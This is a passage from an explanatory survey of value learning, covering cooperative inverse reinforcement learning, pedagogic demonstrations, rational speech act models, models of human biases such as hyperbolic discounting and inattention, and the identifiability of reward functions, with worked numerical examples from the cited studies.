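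Say θ = 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each.

| The human makes | Value to her | The robot then makes | Value to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
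| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), which is less than the 51 she gets from one of each followed by 50 of each whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make one of each for any θ between about 0.446 and 0.554. If the robot knows she reasons this way, it will take "one of each" to mean "roughly indifferent" and still make 50 of each, so neither has a reason to change.

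Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption that demonstrations are expert, because violating it gets them better results.

They also tried this on a simulated grid where several areas could hold reward. The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues had used on taxi routes. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. A demonstrator who considered what the robot would infer also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot behaved better after the instructive demonstrations than after the expert ones, for rewards with three features and with ten.

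A follow-up study varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. The instructive demonstrator did best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from the demonstrations. If it assumes the human acts perfectly, the teacher can do little to show which reward function is correct, because many reward functions have the same optimal path.

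### Finding a strategy for both players

The office-supplies game is small enough to solve by hand. In larger games, the human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on what the robot expects of the human, and so on without end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a single-player planning problem in which θ is hidden, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. But their solution assumes that the human never errs and that the two players agree on a joint strategy beforehand.

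Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfect human with a Boltzmann-rational one:

P(a_H) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

This formula adds b, the robot's current beliefs, to the one from the previous section. Q is now the reward the pair can expect given what the robot believes and how its beliefs will change, so an informative action has a higher value even if it does nothing for the task directly. The robot uses the same formula as its likelihood when it updates b. Fisac and colleagues look for a solution in which the human chooses actions according to how the robot will interpret them, and the robot interprets them as the choices of a human who does this. They calculate the solution backwards from the last turn.

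In their test, a human and a robot cook together, and the human can't tell the robot which recipe she wants. With four recipes, the pair succeeded as follows.

| Human's rationality | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps when the human is very noisy, because her mistakes obscure the signals she intends to send. At β = 5, though, the teaching pair does better than a literal pair with a perfect human.

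In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She stands still for a turn. A literal robot still thinks she wants salad, while a pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach by now if she did, and switches to soup. The human acts the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from how the robot interprets her actions.

The game doesn't always have a unique solution. If a human has a blue button and a red button, blue can mean "fetch the blue object" and red "fetch the red one", but the reverse works just as well if both players expect it. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people settle on the obvious pairing and that robots will need to do the same, but their mathematics doesn't provide a way to choose it. A robot that solved the game alone could therefore arrive at a consistent code that its user doesn't know.

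### Making the calculation feasible

The original method was also extremely slow because, to find the best joint strategy, a planner had to consider every rule that assigns the human an action for each possible θ. If she has three actions and might want any of six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules at every step, each combined with every robot action.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the human knows θ and sees everything else, the planner can calculate the value of each of her actions to her once it has fixed how the robot will respond to each one, and keep only the best. It then searches only over the robot's actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the optimal strategy. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds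 and the new one took 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one handled six in 0.31 seconds. The new method also works with any model of the human that depends only on the values of her actions, including Boltzmann rationality.

One of the larger games they could now solve is set in a kitchen where a sandwich needs meat and two slices of bread, while soup needs meat, one slice of bread and two portions of tomato. After the robot prepares the meat, a literal human picks any ingredient her recipe needs, so she may pick bread, which could mean either dish. In the cooperative solution, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, doing nothing meant soup. Doing nothing has no fixed meaning, so a robot can interpret it only by working out what else the person could have done.

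Malik and colleagues also paired different kinds of human and robot. These are the success rates with four recipes when the human was Boltzmann-rational and the robot expected the human to be.

| | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects a literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Human teaches | 97% | 75% |
| Human is literal | 41% | 48% |

When a person teaches, the result improves whether or not the robot assumes it is being taught. That assumption helps only when it is true, and Milli and Dragan later found it fragile even with people who were trying to teach, as discussed below.

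Learners can contribute more than this. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) trained simulated learners on 100 demonstrations per goal and scored them by multiplying their accuracy at inferring a goal by their accuracy at reaching it. A literal learner with an ordinary demonstrator scored 0.15. Making only the learner pragmatic raised the score to 0.52, and adding a teaching demonstrator raised it to 0.62. "Pragmatic" has a somewhat different meaning in that work, where training pushed the learner to act in ways that let it predict its own goal, so this result doesn't contradict the kitchen result.

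Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with people. Twelve participants cooked with two virtual robots, one designed to expect teaching and one designed to expect a literal human. The first succeeded only marginally more often (p = 0.08), and the difference was clear only with five recipes, the hardest version. Ten of the twelve preferred the first robot, but this is weak evidence because participants knew which robot was the "student" and which the "observer". More usefully, many described behaving the same way with both. One said she always picked ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This is some evidence that people teach machines even when the machine isn't designed to expect it, though ten of the twelve had technical backgrounds.

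### What a speaker leaves unsaid

Language gives the teaching view its most familiar cases. If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", Bob assumes that she left a few, although the sentence would be true if she had eaten them all. The rational speech act model, which Frank and Goodman published in 2012, explains this with the same steps as the grass example. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three lines, where w is a state of the world and u is what the speaker says:

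Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ 1 if u is true in w, and 0 if not

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β × ln L₀(w | u))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

The first line assumes that every state is equally likely beforehand. The second is a Boltzmann choice among sentences, where a sentence scores higher if it makes a literal listener believe the truth more strongly. At β = 1 the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker picks sentences in proportion to the listener's belief in the truth, just as the woman picked her route.

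Say there were three cookies, Alice ate at least one, and she can say "some" or "all". A literal listener who hears "some" gives one, two and three cookies a probability of 1/3 each. If Alice ate all three, "all" would produce a belief of 1 in the truth and "some" a belief of 1/3, so at β = 1 she says "some" only a quarter of the time. If she ate one or two, "some" is the only true option. Bob, hearing "some", therefore puts the probability that she ate them all at

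(1/4) / (1 + 1 + 1/4) = 1/9

With a more careful speaker (β = 3), it falls to 1/57, or under 2%. The same model explains why a listener doesn't take the earlier example, "Do not go into the water", as a request to stand still.

### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers and colleagues adapt the model to rewards. Their speaker tries to make the listener act well, not just believe the truth. In their setting, a guide on a mushroom hunt knows how much each colour and texture is worth and can tell a tourist one thing. This can be an instruction, which names a mushroom to pick, or a description, which gives the value of one feature, for example that blue is worth −2.

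Which is better depends on how long the tourist will be alone. If H is the number of patches the tourist will visit, the speaker values a message at

(1/H) × reward in the current patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches

At H = 1, only the current patch counts, and an instruction is the safest way to get the listener to pick the right mushroom. At H = 4, the unseen patches make up three-quarters of the total. A literal listener can't use an instruction in a patch that lacks the named mushroom, but can still use a description.

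A listener can therefore also infer from the form of the message how far ahead the guide is thinking. If the guide says "pick the spotted red one", a pragmatic listener infers that the guide is thinking about this patch. If the guide says that spots are valuable, the listener infers that the guide is thinking further ahead and has picked a fact worth remembering. Sumers and colleagues' best listener estimates the guide's horizon H and the reward function together.

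The researchers tested this with 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists by choosing messages from drop-down menus, for 2,772 messages in all. Almost everyone used both instructions and descriptions, favouring instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. The researchers then measured how much reward different listeners would collect per choice in future patches after hearing one message. A listener that knew every feature's value would average 1.75.

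| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, with one fixed guess about H | 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the guess |
| Pragmatic, told the true H | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, estimating H | 0.94 |

Estimating H did slightly better than knowing it, apparently because people didn't follow the theory exactly even when the experimenters set H for them. The advantage persisted when learners went on to gather their own experience. After 25 choices, a learner without advice had lost 12.14 points relative to perfect play, compared with 10.23 for one that took the message literally and 9.55 for the pragmatic learner that estimated H.

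The theory assumes that speakers care only about the listener's choices, so it wrongly predicts that they will exaggerate when this improves those choices, for example by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. Participants regularly chose the true message instead, even though it led to worse choices. A listener could infer more than this model does by taking that honesty into account. The pragmatic listener's gains came mostly from instructions, where a literal reading loses the most information. The experiment also told participants which values to communicate, so it tests how well people convey a known reward function, which may be much easier than putting their own values into words.

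### Requests that depend on a plan

Ordinary requests are often ambiguous. If there are three red keys, "Can you pass me the red key?" doesn't specify which one, but someone who can see which door the speaker is walking towards will usually know which to bring. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that uses both a person's words and their actions as evidence of what they want.

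Their human model has a person who works out a joint plan for herself and the assistant, then acts on her part of it with Boltzmann noise. Now and then she speaks. The model takes the next few steps of the joint plan, selects the notable ones, such as handing over a key, and picks a small random subset to mention. A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to put that subset into the words the assistant heard. The assistant considers every possible goal and updates on both sources:

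P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan for that goal) × P(words | plan for that goal)

It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, across the goals it has not ruled out, so it can start helping before it has identified the goal.

The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of the human's goal. If it has stood still so far and assumes this was part of the human's joint plan, it will conclude that she has a goal she needs no help with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier models of cooperation had this flaw, and they avoid it by updating only on the human's actions.

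The researchers tested the assistant on a grid puzzle, where a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and in a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out how many. The assistant was more accurate and more helpful than a system that followed instructions literally and another that watched actions but ignored words. It also beat GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that could process both images and text, though later models might perform differently. The assistant's guesses about goals and its choices of how to help closely matched those of human raters.

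The speaker in this model is only partly pragmatic. She mentions a random selection of useful steps rather than the ones that would best reduce the assistant's uncertainty. The assistant benefits mainly from assuming that her words and actions serve the same plan. This is a weaker assumption than that she chooses her words or actions in order to teach.

### What a teacher needs to know about the learner

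To choose informative behaviour, a teacher must predict how the learner will interpret it. In the grass example, the woman knows that the learner starts with even odds and knows exactly how it updates. Fisac and colleagues likewise assume that the human can work out the robot's beliefs, and they treat her misjudgements as part of the noise in her choices. This is reasonable for small misjudgements, but if she is wrong about what the robot can see or already believes, her errors will all be in the same direction.

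*Show or Tell?* examined one such mismatch, in a cooperative game where teacher and learner might not perceive the same things. The mismatch harmed teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. A designer who wants people to explain their values to a machine in words therefore gets richer information, but depends more on the person and the machine perceiving the same things.

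## The view that specific human biases should be modelled

The man who wants to be asleep by eleven but keeps staying up is a problem for both views so far. His mistake isn't random, since he makes it most nights, and he isn't trying to teach anyone anything. On the third view, the model of the human should include the mistake. If the model includes his temptation to stay up late, then even when he stays up, the learner can infer that he would rather be asleep.

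### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that allows for two kinds of human mistake: false beliefs and inconsistency over time.

The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days and k measures impatience. At k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), so they plan to wait for the $110 and then change their mind on the 30th day. An ordinary discount factor never causes this reversal, because each extra day shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

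In the paper's main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch was closer to where she started. Suppose she values a doughnut at 6 and the café at 15, and k = 1. From her starting point, the nearer branch is two steps away, the branch on her route is three, and the café is five.

| | Nearer branch | Branch on the way | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
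| Value seen from the start | 6/3 = 2 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 |
| Value seen from the door of the branch on the way | – | 6 | 15/3 = 5 |

Alice sets out for a café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and ends up eating a doughnut. Evans and colleagues call her Naive, because she assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now. Beth, who is Sophisticated, has similar preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

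Both women choose actions by the Boltzmann rule, applied to an expected utility that depends on the delay:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Alice and Beth differ only in the next action a′ that each expects to take. Alice expects to choose it as if the delay were still d + 1, while Beth knows she will choose it with the delay reset to 0. The model also allows for false beliefs by having each person plan with their own probabilities for facts, such as whether a shop is open, and update these when they see something new.

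The learner uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer the person's utilities, beliefs and impatience k, the amount of noise, and whether the person is Naive, Sophisticated or consistent. With the numbers above and no noise, Alice's walk implies that the café is worth between 12 and 18 to her. If it were worth less than 12, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more than 18, she would have walked past the second one. A learner that allows only for noise has to treat her route as a mistake, whichever place she prefers.

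Evans and colleagues also showed their learner three walks by one person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one following Beth's detour to the café. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

They then compared the learner with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the café rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for these people and for the model, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation. Finally, 50 people saw the same three walks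 as the learner, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to confirm the learner's answer, but it suggests that people don't just count choices.

These experiments test whether the model's inferences about other people match ours, not whether they are correct. The walkers were invented, so they had no real preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

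Allowing for more kinds of mistake also makes the evidence more ambiguous. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The learner has to keep both explanations open until it has more evidence.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Psychologists have documented many biases besides impatience, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, looked for a systematic way to describe them. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of being in state s for someone who acts optimally:

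V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to the next state s′. For each action, the equation averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, then takes the highest average. Because V appears on both sides, a computer starts with a guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues model each bias by changing one part of this calculation.

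| Bias | Change to the equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | A smaller γ, or only h rounds of the calculation | At h = 1, only the immediate reward counts |
| Illusion of control | Pⁿ in place of P, rescaled to add up to 1 | At n = 2, an 80% chance feels like 94% |
| Optimism | P × exp(ω × value of the outcome), rescaled | At ω = 1, an even chance of 2 points or nothing feels like an 88% chance of the 2 points |
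| Loss aversion | log(1 + r) for gains, −c × log(1 + size of loss) for losses | At c = 2, an even bet to win or lose 10 points feels like losing 1.2 on average |

A negative ω models a pessimist, and an n below 1 models someone who thinks the world is more random than it is. Chan and colleagues model hyperbolic discounting and an excessive focus on the best moment in the same way. Boltzmann rationality also fits the scheme, since it replaces the maximum with a noisy choice.

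They tested the effect on inference in 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states and two actions. Each action led to one of two next states. Leaving any of three particular states earned a reward, and each of these three rewards could take four values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person with a known bias produced 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour, and the learner calculated the exact Bayesian probability of every reward function. The score was the log loss, −ln P(true reward function), so lower is better. A learner that gives all 64 the same probability scores ln 64, or 4.16.

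### Mistakes that give information away

Chan and colleagues found that when the learner knew a person's bias exactly, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than rational behaviour. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps of behaviour, the best was optimism at ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise at β = 10. (At n = 0.1 an 80% chance feels like 53%, so despite the bias's name, this person underestimates their control.) These are the best settings for each bias. Many others made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, so the result doesn't show that biased behaviour is usually more informative.

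Their driving example shows how this happens. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, and the learner must infer how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between the two cars in every case. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed starts to overtake the front car by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. So only the short-sighted driver's behaviour depends on the preference the learner must infer.

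Mutual information measures this dependence. It is the learner's uncertainty about the reward function before seeing the person's policy, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(R; policy) = H(R) − H(R | policy)

H is the entropy from the derivation of the Boltzmann formula. The driving simulation had four equally likely weights on speed, so H(R) was ln 4, or 1.386 nats. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.696 nats, about half the total. Those who planned five steps ahead revealed 0.562 nats, and those who planned seven steps ahead revealed only 0.004 nats.

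Chan and colleagues prove that the difference can be as large as the uncertainty. Suppose one action earns a whole number of points between 1 and N, and the other earns nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so the learner can't infer the number from their policy. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 point, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. Each number gives a different policy, so the learner can infer the number exactly. But the proof assumes that the learner knows the whole policy, and estimating it takes data. To distinguish 9 points from 10, the learner would have to tell whether the person takes the worthless action once in 8,000 choices or once in 22,000.

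Bias can work like teaching. In the office-supplies game, a person deliberately gave up a little reward to reveal what she wanted, and a biased person can do the same by accident. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might work for a chosen robot task, but we can't choose the biases of the people whose values we want to learn.

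### Treating a biased person as noisy

The same simulations give a more practical reason to model biases. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 about people who were biased in other ways, inference became much worse, by far more than it differed between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

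A learner can do worse than its prior by becoming confident of something false. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further off. The Boltzmann learner assumes they considered both, and infers that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much. If its probability for the truth falls to 0.001, its log loss is 6.9, compared with 4.16 for an even spread over the 64 possibilities in the random decision processes.

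Part of this damage may come from the high value of β. Going by Ghosal and colleagues' results, the case against the noisy model is weaker if the designer estimates β, but it doesn't disappear.

A designer doesn't need a perfect alternative either. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but had the wrong value for its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Some simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while others discounted the future too steeply. A learner that had the type slightly wrong, mistaking one of these kinds of short-sightedness for the other, also did better than the Boltzmann learner. Knowing roughly what is wrong with someone's planning avoids much of the harm, but the learner needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

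### Learning a person's habits

Someone who doesn't know which bias a person has could still assume that the person will be consistent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who has taken route A to work four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the reward function is known, the ordinary Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones.

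Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. This is a prior over ways of behaving, and the learner updates it with each action it sees. As a simplified case, suppose there are only two habits, "usually A" and "usually B", which people follow 90% of the time, and that "usually B" starts out three times as likely because it is the better route. After four days of A, the odds in favour of "usually A" are (1/3) × 9⁴, or 2,187 to 1. The learner now predicts A with a probability of 90%. A model that kept treating the days as separate, with B three times as likely as A, would stay at 25%.

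The exact calculation covers every possible policy, so a neural network approximates it, taking a list of random numbers as an extra input. Each list produces a different policy, and training pushes the policies to earn high reward and to vary. Before it is used with a new person, the learner needs a model of the task and its reward but no data from people.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Within a single game of about three minutes, the policy model learned to predict players almost as well as a model trained on a large set of other people's games. Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. Some of that gap arose because players stood still for most of the game. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded those moments, Boltzmann rationality improved, but the policy model still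 predicted players better.

They also trained artificial partners to play alongside a simulated human. Partners that expected the policy model's range of habits did better than those that expected Boltzmann rationality. But giving a partner a memory, so that it could adapt to the individual, made little difference.

In all of this, the reward function was known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model which predicts people better should also infer rewards better, but they leave this for later work. It doesn't follow automatically, because when the commuter's preferences are unknown, four days on route A could reflect a habit or a liking for the view.

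### What people fail to notice

People also make mistakes because they can't attend to everything. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. The driver tends to choose a set of objects C that makes for a good plan without being too much to keep in mind:

P(C) ∝ exp(value of planning with C − number of objects in C + bias towards C)

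The plan's value is what it actually achieves, including any collision with something the driver ignored. The bias reflects experience, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay less attention to ice than someone from North Dakota.

In their grid world, a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4, and the driver loses 100 points for hitting a parked car. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses the first icy patch but avoids the second. A driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

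If someone drives on ice because they haven't seen it, ordinary IRL would still look for a reward that explains the choice. Banerjee and colleagues tried this by letting the learner add a bonus for ice and adjust the noise and the discount factor. Even the best fit was poor. The real driver used two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly used the first and sometimes never reached the goal.

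They then simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 drives. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car is so bad that nearly every driver takes parked cars into account, so the bias has little effect on behaviour.

The method also worked in a more realistic simulator, using ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Twelve minutes of driving was enough to recover three biases about which vehicles a driver watches. The other cars followed paths that people had driven, but the biased drivers were artificial. Banerjee and colleagues again assumed a known reward function, and each driver's attention stayed fixed for the whole scene. Evans and colleagues did infer wants and mistakes together, but only on a small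 map with a few restaurants.

### People who are still learning

Inexperience also causes systematic mistakes, and these change over time. The introduction described Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about a film viewer who is still discovering what they like. Their proofs show why the observer's conclusions depend so much on how the viewer learns.

Suppose a viewer watches a thriller every night. They may love thrillers and care nothing for other films, or they may like all films equally. In both cases no other film would have suited them better, so they count as a no-regret learner, meaning one whose average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero. The two cases produce identical viewing records, so any guess an observer makes about the viewer's values will be wrong by a fixed amount every night in at least one of them.

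The observer can still find the best choice by predicting that the viewer will repeat their last choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, following these predictions leads to a total shortfall at most one point larger than the viewer's own. That would be enough for a service that only has to pick tonight's film, but the predictions don't measure how much the viewer would mind a different one.

Now suppose the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule, with estimates of each film's value that converge on the truth. If they end up choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, the observer can calculate the difference in value as

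ln(0.73 / 0.27) / β

which is 1 point at β = 1. This viewer never stops choosing the worse option now and then, and those choices reveal the size of the preference, as in the example from Chan and colleagues. The method needs to know β, and it needs more data when the viewer rarely chooses one of the options.

Both results assume that people eventually learn from experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people with confirmation bias, who tend to see bad results as good when they expected good ones. The paper proves that such a person can get stuck on a worse option forever. An observer that copies the person's last choice would get stuck as well.

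Biechy and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from observing a person's choices. Suppose a viewer remembers 90% of good evenings as good, but also 30% of bad ones. If one series is good 80% of the time and another 40%, the viewer will remember them as good 78% and 54% of the time. An unbiased viewer for whom those were the true rates would behave in exactly the same way, so no number of observed choices can distinguish the two viewers.

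This proof covers a fixed bias that doesn't depend on what the person expects. Nobody yet knows whether observation is enough to detect confirmation bias, but an experiment can detect it. If the system makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, while someone with confirmation bias who was already confident in it keeps choosing it. The drawback is that the system has to disappoint people on purpose.

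### Too many biases to list

Critics can object that the list of human biases is long and probably incomplete, so a designer can't write them all into a model. The finding that a roughly correct type is often good enough partly answers this objection. Researchers have also tried to avoid having to list biases. Some learn the planner from data, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This requires examples in which the rewards are already known, and the people it is later used with must behave in the same way as those in the examples.

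Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Boltzmann model but give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

turns this into a weight. With k = 10 and a threshold t of 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

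Modelling specific biases can let the learner discount particular choices, which a single β can't do. If the learner could tell on which nights the man who stays up late was giving in to temptation, it could largely ignore those nights and learn from the rest.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. They made the training data favour the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on this data, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 lowered this to 1.8%, while the adjusted version raised it to 67.6%.

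The method still depends on recognising each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge spotted more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four kinds on which the judge was close to guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each kind to correct the judge's consistent errors. So the judge replaces a mathematical model of every bias, but someone still has to know what the biases are. The researchers could also treat one answer to each question as unbiased, but there is often no such answer when people disagree about values.

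### Simulated biases are not people

Most of the evidence in this section comes from simulated people whose biases the researchers wrote as formulas. A learner given the correct formula will naturally do well on behaviour that the formula produced. Real people have several biases at once, and these may not follow neat formulas.

Some studies do use real people. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a model of people based on prospect theory, the account of risky choice from which Chan and colleagues took their version of loss aversion. People often prefer a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. In user studies, the prospect-theory model predicted people's suboptimal choices more accurately than a noisily rational model did. Together with the Overcooked results, this is good evidence that modelling systematic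 mistakes improves predictions of what people do.

Evidence that modelling specific biases improves inferences about what real people want is much harder to get. Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulations because researchers can't assign someone a bias or directly observe anyone's true reward function. Researchers could ask people what they want, but interpreting the answers would require another assumption about how biases affect what people say.

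## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The first three views all start from an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. According to the fourth, a learner cannot get that assumption from behaviour alone. Even if it watched someone forever, in every possible situation, it could not tell which actions reflect what the person wants and which are mistakes.

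Some ambiguity remains even when the learner's assumption is correct, and it is easier to start there.

### What a correct model leaves open

Even with the correct human model, a learner can't distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change the behaviour of a person who never errs, so the learner can't detect it. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, a learner that knows β can recover the scale. In a task that never ends, adding 5 points to every reward changes neither person's behaviour, because they collect the extra points whatever they do.

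Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a café has a potential of 10, everywhere else has 0, and γ is 0.9. Walking into the café earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Leaving at the next step loses 10 points, which discounting reduces to 9. Staying forever loses 1 point at every step, and the discounted losses also total 9, so the changes cancel out whatever the person does.

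Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. It is therefore harmless for a machine that only needs a good policy, but it can mislead someone who examines the reward function to learn what the person values. In the example, the person may not care about the café at all.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits a given noisy policy π. For a person who follows the Boltzmann rule with the "soft" Q, these are

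R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

Here v is the value to the person of being in each state, and the policy does not constrain it. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function contains 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

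The last term depends on where each action leads, so a reward function that fits in one environment may fail in another. Suppose a woman keeps turning left, which takes her to a café. She may like the café or she may like turning left, and both explanations predict the same behaviour until the café moves.

### Watching people in several environments

Moving the café would therefore be a useful experiment. Amin and Singh studied how much such experiments can reveal in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They regard ambiguity about scale and constants as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents, and show that the right experiments can remove all other ambiguity.

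In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. An experimenter can find out which by adding walls. If the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the experimenter also learns something about how much it values each.

An experimenter who can freely rearrange the world needs few environments to measure how much an agent values each state. The experimenter first finds the agent's best state by having it choose between pairs of states in a knockout tournament, and finds the worst state in a similar way. The agent then chooses between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. If it is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best state, it values that state at 0.7,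 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Each environment tests many states at once, so about 27 environments would be enough to measure 1,000 states to within 0.01. The proof assumes that the agent never errs and that rewards depend only on the state.

Noisy choices reveal the size of a preference. Cao and colleagues prove that, when choices are noisy, observing behaviour in two environments or under two discount factors is typically enough to determine the reward function up to a constant.

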